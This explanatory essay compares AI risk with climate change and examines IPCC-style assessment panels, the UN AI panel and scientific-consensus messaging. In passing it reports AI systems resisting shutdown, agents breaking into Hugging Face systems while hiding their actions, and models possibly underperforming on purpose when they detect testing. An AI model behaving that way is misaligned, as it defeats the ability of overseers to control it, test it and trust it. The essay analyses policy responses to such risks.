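# Comparing AI Risk to Climate Change: What the Analogy Conveys and What It Costs

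## What does comparing AI risk to climate change claim?

Scientists, campaigners and AI executives often explain the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by comparing them to climate change. Both are side effects of something people want, both cross borders, and experts warn that both could do far more harm than they have so far. In October 2023, just before a global summit on AI safety in Britain, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the Guardian that the world should treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He said that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate, that people were now living with the consequences, and that the world must not repeat that delay with AI. He proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel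 on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He also wanted an AI-safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hassabis later cited climate as a reason for pessimism about cooperation. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris where the US and UK declined to sign the communiqué, Hassabis said "Just look at climate" in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). By July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis had moved to a different model, a US standards body patterned on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. The climate comparison still appears in the news. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) introduces both dangers as human-caused and frightening.

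### AI risk and collective action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. People who compare AI risk to climate change usually mean catastrophic risks, mostly from misuse or loss of control.

Misuse means that a person, group or state uses AI to do great harm, for instance by developing a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In July 2026 a United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and Rudaw reported its further finding that some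 systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. (The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts in 2025. Its role is to assess evidence, and it has no regulatory powers, as UN News (2026) explains.)

Readers also need the idea of a *collective-action problem*, in which all would gain from restraint but each gains more by leaving it to others. Suppose ten companies can each earn 3 units by cutting a corner, and every cut corner costs each of the ten companies 1 unit. A company that cuts the corner comes out 2 units ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten cut it, each earns 3 and loses 10, leaving it 7 units worse off than if nobody had. Greenhouse gas emissions roughly fit this pattern, since a country pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts but gets a small share of the benefit. AI development may fit it too, since a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals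 and still faces the danger they create. Hassabis describes the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

### Three comparisons in one

Someone who says that AI risk is like climate change could be making a proposal about institutions, giving advice about persuasion, or making a claim about the structure of the problem. Speakers often don't distinguish between the three.

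The institutional comparison uses some part of climate governance as a template. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC but reporting perhaps every six months. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, draws lessons for AI summits from the UN climate conferences, while acknowledging that the 2015 Paris commitments on emissions failed to avert warming. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on the European Union's trading scheme, which caps total emissions and lets polluters buy and sell permits. Emissions under that scheme have fallen by about 47%.

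The persuasive comparison is about how to talk to the public. AI safety advocates can do what climate communicators did, which was to tell people what share of scientists agree, publicize official assessments and describe what would happen if nobody acted. Chatonsky does some of this, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years and arguing that warnings from the people building a technology deserve heavy weight.

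The structural comparison is the claim that the two problems work in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the shared features as global coordination, long-term risk, and conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used the comparison to answer people who think it's too early to worry about AI. He argues that nobody says it's too soon to act on climate harms that will arrive later this century, so distance in time isn't a sufficient reason to wait. In a passage that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, he adds that the timing of superhuman AI is less predictable, so it might arrive sooner than expected.

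The structural, institutional and messaging claims need separate evidence. Governments could benefit from a good summary of AI research even if AI harm looks nothing like warming. Two problems could also have the same structure even though messages that worked for one fail for the other. In his 2023 statement, Hassabis moved from a structural point (delay is harmful when countries must coordinate) to an institutional one (AI needs a body like the IPCC), but the second doesn't follow from the first. The IPCC was founded in 1988, and most of the slow response he complained about happened after that.

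### What an analogy brings with it

A speaker who compares AI risk to climate change usually has one or two shared features in mind, but the listener draws on everything they already believe about climate change and applies whatever seems to fit to AI.

For instance, an advocate says "AI risk is like climate change" and means that it's urgent and global. A listener who thinks climate change is serious but survivable concludes the same about AI. The software engineer Barak Gila argues that AI risk is like climate change because it is "real, but not existential". He reaches this view even though his premises include autonomous AI agents that nobody has managed to align with human wishes.

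*Against most AI risk analogies* argues more broadly that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments and assuming that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them, when often none does. Switching to another analogy doesn't solve this problem. Comparisons to nuclear war suggest sudden destruction and, according to CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The climate comparison should therefore be judged by which extra inferences it invites and whether they are false, since other analogies invite them too.

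### Newman's case for the comparison

Steve Newman argued for the comparison at length in 2023, in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. He starts with the structure the two problems share. Heat waves, drought and sea level rise all result from the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and misinformation, job loss and machines that escape human control all result from growing AI capability. Each has many inputs, such as transport, rice farming and cement for greenhouse gases, and bigger budgets, better training methods and custom chips for AI capability. The most obvious remedies, using drastically less energy or building no new models, are so burdensome that people need innovation to make restraint bearable.

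Newman also argues that neither problem has a natural safe level. Each tenth of a degree of warming makes things somewhat worse, and targets like 1.5°C are "rallying cries", not properties of the climate system. A limit on the size of AI models would be just as arbitrary. Newman acknowledges one big exception, the threshold at which AI could escape human control, but sets it aside because nobody knows where it is.

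That exception seems too large to set aside. Loss of control is one of the two main catastrophes that the comparison is supposed to convey, so the parallel holds best for spam, job loss and automated crime, and worst for the danger that motivates many of the people who use it. If risk rises smoothly, a little more restraint adds a little more safety, but if it jumps at an unknown threshold, the sensible thing is to stay well short of where that threshold might be.

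Newman concludes from the history of climate policy that AI safety advocates should plan for the long term. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they did in 2023, and there was no obvious way to cut emissions without giving up prosperity. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. When the US Congress finally passed large climate subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, many of the well-designed details came from organizations that had spent years working out policies and getting to know politicians. Newman thinks AI safety also needs durable organizations, early wins even if they are small, a hopeful tone, and a broad coalition that welcomes people worried about any AI harm.

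I would be easy to overlook how much this depends on timing.

The advice rests on Newman's 2023 assumption that the really serious risks were medium- and long-term. Thirty-six years passed between that first climate conference and the Paris Agreement, but Hassabis now expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within "a few short years".

Newman concedes a good deal. Several differences make AI the harder problem:

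- Instruments can measure warming objectively, but nothing comparable exists for AI capabilities, still less for AI risks. (This weakens the one-channel argument too, since "capability" is a bundle of skills and greenhouse gas concentration is a number.)
- Progress on safety is hard to see. A wind farm makes a better photograph than another year without a disaster.
- Clean energy often beats dirty energy on price, which brings along people who don't care about the climate. Safe AI probably won't beat unsafe AI that way.
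- AI will probably move faster, possibly much faster, and in the worst case it could kill everyone.

Other differences favor AI safety. It costs very little compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system, if one ignores the benefits lost by going slower. Delay and red tape tend to help AI safety, whereas they now mostly obstruct green projects. And many AI practitioners admit that the danger is real, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history.

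### Five lessons from a climate campaigner

Newman mostly looked to climate for successes. A campaigner who had spent most of a career on climate, and began reading about AI safety in the summer of 2026, came back with a list of mistakes. *Notes from the other existential risk* gives five:

1. Campaigners built a cliff that wasn't there. The 1.5°C target focused minds, but the science pointed to many separate thresholds, and when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C the movement had to explain that it hadn't lost. Arguments over the arrival date of human-level AI may be setting the same trap.
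2. They treated adaptation as surrender. Preparing for harm stayed underfunded for decades because it sounded like giving up on prevention. AI safety needs both.
3. They were mostly wrong about China. It helped to sink the 2009 Copenhagen summit and now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, so casting it as a permanent adversary on AI could prove costly.
4. They mistook facts and fear for persuasion. Messages about scientific agreement didn't connect with daily life, and constant doom produced denial and helplessness. When the AI company Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64% named job loss and only 27% named rogue AI.
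5. They overestimated what a crisis can do. Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods didn't bring proportionate change. Following the writer Roman Krznaric, the campaigner argues that a crisis needs a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas alongside it, and that AI safety has the ideas but lacks the movement.

The fourth lesson counts against the persuasive comparison, because someone from inside the climate movement is advising AI advocates not to communicate as it did. This is one person's hindsight, though, and it is hard to tell afterward which habits held the movement back and which merely accompanied a hard problem.

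### Where the two problems differ

The campaigner also says the analogy fails in some ways. Climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies lead AI development. Restraint is also harder to argue for with AI, because people say it could cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels. The two risks also differ in speed. *Climate change and longtermism* puts the most likely rise in sea level under current policy at 75 cm this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. The UN's AI panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

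| Feature | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Greenhouse gases from energy, industry and farming | Growing AI capability, through misuse or loss of control |
| Speed | Decades to millennia | Months to years for capability; timing of harm unknown |
| Actors | Billions of emitters | A handful of leading developers and perhaps a dozen or two states |
| Measurability | Thermometers, satellites, ice cores | No agreed measure of risk |
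| Reversibility | Some changes last millennia; Newman sees no plausible path to extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of control would allow no recovery |
| Benefits forgone | Cheap fossil energy, which clean sources can increasingly replace | Medicines, research and economic growth, with no clear substitute |

There are three main objections to comparing AI risk to climate change. Climate change is a partisan subject, especially in the United States, so the comparison may turn people who had no view of AI safety against it. Warming is gradual, so the comparison may suggest that there are decades in which to respond. Almost everyone contributes to warming, so the comparison may suggest that the public shares responsibility for AI risk, when a few companies and governments make the decisions that matter.

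Some articles already illustrate the partisan objection. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom* attacks the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, for merely adding to a "catalog of apocalypses". *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change But Play Down* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website popular with climate skeptics, is more awkward for advocates. It accuses governments of exaggerating the danger of climate change and dismissing the danger of AI. Readers who agree are potential allies on AI, but telling them that AI is the new climate change would probably lose their support.

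## What does an IPCC for AI do, and can it keep pace?

The call for an IPCC for AI has already helped lead to a UN panel on AI, which began work in early 2026. The panel is less like the IPCC than people often suggest, because its designers left out the step in which governments approve the text. That step gives the IPCC much of its political weight but also causes much of its delay.

### How the IPCC writes a report

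The IPCC does no research of its own. It gathers what climate scientists have already published and tells governments what it adds up to. The procedure, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, describe it, runs roughly like this:

1. Governments help settle the questions and the outline, and they nominate experts.
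2. The chosen authors split into working groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. They assess the peer-reviewed research and draft a long technical report.
3. Outside experts and governments review the drafts, and the authors revise them.
4. The authors condense the report into a Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from 195 governments then go through the summary line by line until they all accept it.

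A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and five to seven according to Pouget and colleagues. The IPCC's authors stay responsible for the science throughout, so the bargaining at the end is about what the summary emphasizes and how strongly it is worded.

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the IPCC's summary, so they can't easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the IPCC's assessments with forming the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. Pouget and colleagues add that negotiating the text is useful in itself, because the officials involved also work on other negotiations and on domestic policy.

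Government approval slows the reports and probably makes them less candid. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions of climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Velasco and colleagues note that the IPCC depends partly on voluntary donors, who may influence its priorities, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more heated. The delay is tolerable in climate science because the main quantity, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, rises by only about 4% over a six-year cycle. The last report is therefore still a decent guide when the next one arrives.

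### Proposals since 2023

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) made the same case at greater length in October 2023, the month of Hassabis's statement. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They complained that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI, and wanted a body that could tell lawmakers which models exist, what those models can do, who is deploying them and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

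Suleyman and Schmidt wanted something with the IPCC's authority, but a good part of that authority comes from diplomats. A panel of scientists can be as expert as the IPCC's authors and still produce a document that no government feels bound by.

Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a list of design principles. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The panel would deal only with safety and security, and would have no authority over regulation or policy. It would help produce benchmarks where agreed measures were missing, and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information.

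Executives of the companies that an IPCC for AI would study played a large part in proposing it, and their proposal gave it no regulatory powers. That doesn't make it a bad idea. But Suleyman and Schmidt also warned against rushing into "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood the technology, and a skeptic could reasonably worry that the panel would become an excuse to delay regulation.

Governments quickly set up a smaller version of an IPCC for AI. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had contributions from 100 experts, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organization of mostly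 rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment on the text but couldn't block any of it. An update on reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring them followed in October 2025, and a second full edition came out in February 2026.

This is far faster than the IPCC, but the speed has made the report somewhat narrower and less authoritative. Pouget and colleagues, writing when only the interim version existed, pointed out that it did not cover narrower tools such as facial recognition, left out AI's benefits and had no way to use proprietary data. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part, and the British government alone had set the rules. Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative".

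Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, and it argues that no single body can do the whole job. Including every government makes a report slower, and covering every government's concerns makes it less coherent. Insisting on peer review shuts out the newest evidence. They therefore recommended two reports:

- The UN would produce one together with governments, on IPCC lines, over a cycle of several years. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks.
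- Independent scientists would write the other every year, on the risks of the most advanced systems only. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes could host it.

They also warned that a purely technical, scientist-led panel under UN auspices might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings.

The UN then built something close to what they had warned against. During the negotiations, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested a middle way, in which experts would write the reports and a council of 40 states could add dissenting footnotes or, with a two-thirds majority, change the wording. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that those countries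 wanted a way for governments to guide the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. In the end, governments got a say in who sits on the panel but not in what it writes.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
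| Control of the text | Authors draft, and governments approve the summary line by line | Independent experts under a chair, with comments from countries' advisers | 40 experts, with no government approval |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Rhythm | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | A year, with thematic briefs in between |

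### The UN AI panel's first reports

The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's reports should be useful to policymakers without telling them which policies to adopt. Each annual report informs a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and thematic briefs cover issues that arise between reports.

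The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers a wide range of topics, including breast cancer screening, teachers' use of AI, jobs, minority languages and child safety. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists.

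Part of the trouble is that tests become less useful as models improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of PhD-level science, the best models now answer about 95% of questions correctly, which leaves little room to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models may also detect that they are being tested and could then score below their ability on tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone told them to.

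The panel's first thematic brief followed on September 21. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which announced the brief, lists three conditions that researchers had warned could together cause a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. The panel found all three in the Hugging Face break-in.

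The brief drew the mundane lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also drew the graver lesson that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

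The two documents illustrate how quickly this kind of evidence becomes outdated. In July, the panel's example of AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratory settings. Less than twelve weeks later, Bengio described an incident "in a real system, not a laboratory".

Pouget and colleagues feared that the UN setting would keep the panel away from catastrophic risk, but so far it hasn't. The July report covered a wide range of topics, but the panel then devoted its first brief to loss of control. They also worried that a panel of scientists would struggle to win governments over, and that concern looks better founded.

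### How governments have voted

In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favor and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN shouldn't try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anything, so the US seems to object to what might follow from its work.

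The month before, President Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies, even though American delegates had been able to contest every line of the IPCC's summaries for decades. Giving governments similar approval rights over an AI panel's summaries may well win the support of many of them, but such rights evidently don't guarantee the cooperation of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

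In a second vote, in November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) took these figures from the UN's press release. Russia introduced the draft, which affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and dealt with support for the panel.

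This vote was much less favorable than February's 117 to 2, but the objections were mostly about things other than the panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United States said that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. In February, the EU, Australia and Norway joined a statement welcoming the panel. These governments seem to accept the panel but to disagree with Russia, Cuba and others about who should steer the UN's work on AI.

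### Can a yearly report keep up?

The panel's doubling time of four to seven months comes from one study of certain software tasks. It refers to the length of the tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a human programmer. Over a year, that length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) if it doubled every seven months, or 8 (2^(12/4)) if it doubled every four.

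| Time between reports | Example | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Chatonsky's proposed panel | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | UN AI panel | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | The intergovernmental biodiversity panel (IPBES) | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 6 years | IPCC | about 1,250-fold | about 262,000-fold |

Even at the slow rate, if AI systems could do one-hour tasks at the start of an IPCC-style cycle, they could do 1,250-hour tasks by the end, equivalent to about seven months of full-time work.

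The bottom row isn't a forecast. The trend comes from one kind of task and could speed up or slow down, and danger doesn't rise in strict proportion to the length of the tasks a system can handle. But the case against a six-year cycle holds even if the trend slows sharply. If doubling took 21 months, three times as long as in the slow estimate, six years would still bring an elevenfold change, which is more than a yearly report faces at the fast rate.

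The lag is also longer than the interval between reports, because some of the evidence is already old when a report comes out. The July report's chart of test scores stops in the spring of 2026. The UN AI panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, so an official who reads the current one just before then will be reading about systems that are a year old.

The panel has addressed the criticism of slowness mainly by dropping government approval and allowing itself to publish briefs. The September brief explained an incident after the fact, but it appeared in the same season, which no IPCC-style process could have managed. Here too, speed has drawbacks. Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders.

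Annual reports can sometimes give advance warning. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 session on the second International AI Safety Report, where Bengio was asked what had changed since the first edition. He picked out autonomous agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and reduce human oversight. The incident at OpenAI happened a few months later. Annual reports with briefs in between therefore seem fast enough to warn governments what kinds of danger are coming, but they are much too slow for judging whether a particular new model is safe to release.

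More frequent reports can't make up for missing methods of modeling risk, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that experts don't agree on the state of the art in modeling AI risk. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system that operates in open-ended settings. Most research on catastrophic AI risk therefore remains qualitative, and a panel that summarized it every year still couldn't offer anything like the IPCC's temperature projections.

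### Evidence, independence and power

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but an AI panel depends much more on the companies it studies. The UN AI panel found that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosures, but for now assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

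Suleyman and Schmidt anticipated this problem. They argued that a trusted body would create expectations about sharing even before any law did, and that if companies held back, it could still compile everything public in one reliable place. The claim about compiling has held up well, since much of the July report's value lies in gathering scattered public evidence. But their expectation about sharing looks too hopeful, because almost three years after their article, the panel still said that developers control the flow of safety data. The panel suggests standardized, independent testing of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face. This would require access to the models themselves, which a body that reviews published research doesn't have.

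Critics can also object to the panel's membership. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and some of those companies face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavorable research. Morse and colleagues would have barred anyone with direct industry ties from the central committee, while allowing up to three such people in each working group of 15 to 20. The panel's 10% share would fall within the limit for a working group but break the rule for the central committee. The founding resolution also left the panel's procedures vague, and Britain urged the members to agree on working rules and publish them.

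So far the reports don't seem captured by industry. The first criticizes companies for designing their own safety evaluations, and the first brief is about a failure at OpenAI. Excluding industry altogether would also deprive the panel of knowledge, because much of the newest research happens inside companies. But omission is harder to rule out, since outsiders would have no way of knowing if a member quietly steered the panel away from a topic to protect an employer.

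The history of other science panels is fairly reassuring about the remaining complaint, that the panel has no power to act. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, created in 1955, sets no standards and enforces nothing, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its findings when shaping safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think that separating the science from enforcement helped the committee stay trusted through periods of geopolitical tension. Other science panels work under a treaty, like the one that assesses the ozone layer for the Montreal Protocol.

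In each of these cases, however, someone else was in a position to use the science. Hassabis's 2023 list included a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency as well as one like the IPCC, but governments have built only the second, and the Global Dialogue is just a place to talk. UN News reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the July report, and they can follow that advice without a treaty. For now, any effect the panel has on AI developers will have to come through national laws.

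## Does telling people that experts agree work for AI risk?

National laws on AI need public support, and climate campaigners have long tried to build support for climate action by telling people how many scientists agree. Their best-known message is that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. In experiments, this message corrects beliefs about how many scientists agree but does little to change which policies people support. A more basic problem for AI safety advocates who want to copy it is that AI researchers agree about much less.

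### The 97% figure

Most people who quote the 97% figure rely on a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues. Cook's team collected 11,944 abstracts of climate papers from 1991 to 2011, and volunteers rated whether each one endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. Of those that did, 97.1% endorsed the view.

Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position, but a paper on ocean chemistry, for example, has little reason to restate what its readers already accept. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, the share taking no position fell to about a third, and endorsement among the rest was still 97%.

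In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the *gateway belief model* to explain how such a figure could persuade people. In this model, hearing the figure raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes the person more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it. Those beliefs and worries raise support for public action. Perceived agreement is the gateway, so the message can only work on people who initially underestimate the agreement.

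### A test in 27 countries

Most early experiments on the consensus message used American participants. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) covered 10,527 people on six continents. One group read the 97% message, a second read that message plus a statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and a third read a control text. Beforehand, participants put scientific agreement at about 85% on average, so most underestimated it.

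The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column below converts *d* into a rank, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the average person who read it would rank 50th out of 100 people who hadn't read it.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | 95% interval | Rank out of 100 |
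|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68th |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54th |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52nd |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51st |

Participants learned what scientists think, changed their own beliefs slightly, and supported public action about as much as before. They saw a short message only once, and the researchers reasonably point out that small effects can matter when a message costs little to spread. The participants also weren't typical of their countries, since 68% had a university degree.

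Adding the 88% figure had no additional effect on worry, belief in a crisis or support for action. Participants had already guessed 84% on average, which left little to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people, because earlier studies found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists weakens the message. If that's right, it's a serious problem for AI, where experts disagree much more.

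### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how group loyalties affect views of science, thought consensus messages address the wrong problem. He argued that people decide who counts as a real expert partly by whether that person agrees with their own group, so they judge a new figure about expert agreement the same way. Campaigners had also publicized scientific agreement for years while Americans remained divided. In 2017 Kahan reanalyzed the data behind the gateway belief model and argued that people who read the message hadn't become meaningfully more supportive of action than people who hadn't.

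Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the model predicts an indirect effect through beliefs and worry, which a simple comparison of two groups can miss. The 27-country results show why this is hard to settle. The message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 and belief in human causes by 0.10, about a fifth as much. If policy support rose by a fifth of that, the gain would be 0.02. The researchers found a gain of 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

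The results do count against one version of Kahan's worry, that the message backfires on people who are inclined to reject it. Right-leaning participants and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, mainly because they started further from the truth. But the researchers checked this only for estimates of scientific agreement, not for policy support. Someone can learn that 97% of scientists agree and still oppose a carbon tax. Kahan seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people accept the figure, but mostly right that accepting it changes little else.

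### What surveys of AI experts find

Recent surveys find plenty of concern about AI, but nothing close to 97% agreement that it will probably cause a catastrophe. The results also vary a lot with the question.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make regular forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel's organizers asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An advocate could honestly quote either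 number if they also said which scenario it assumes.

Other surveys give higher numbers for milder disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, letting them read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the study to the public, leads with the 18-risk result. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual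 risks above or below 10%.

People who work on preventing catastrophe are more worried. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people due to attend a summit in 2026 estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't specify AI as the cause. The median estimate was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Even people invited for their interest in the subject disagreed widely about how large the danger is.

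*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. About 5% completed the survey, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of researchers named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. The team's own summary, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not".

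That question didn't let respondents say "I don't know" or name a second worry, so it can't support such a broad conclusion. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues make a better point when they criticize surveys that ask for probabilities. Such surveys treat researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future, and a single number doesn't show how unsure the person giving it may be.

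### One survey, three headlines

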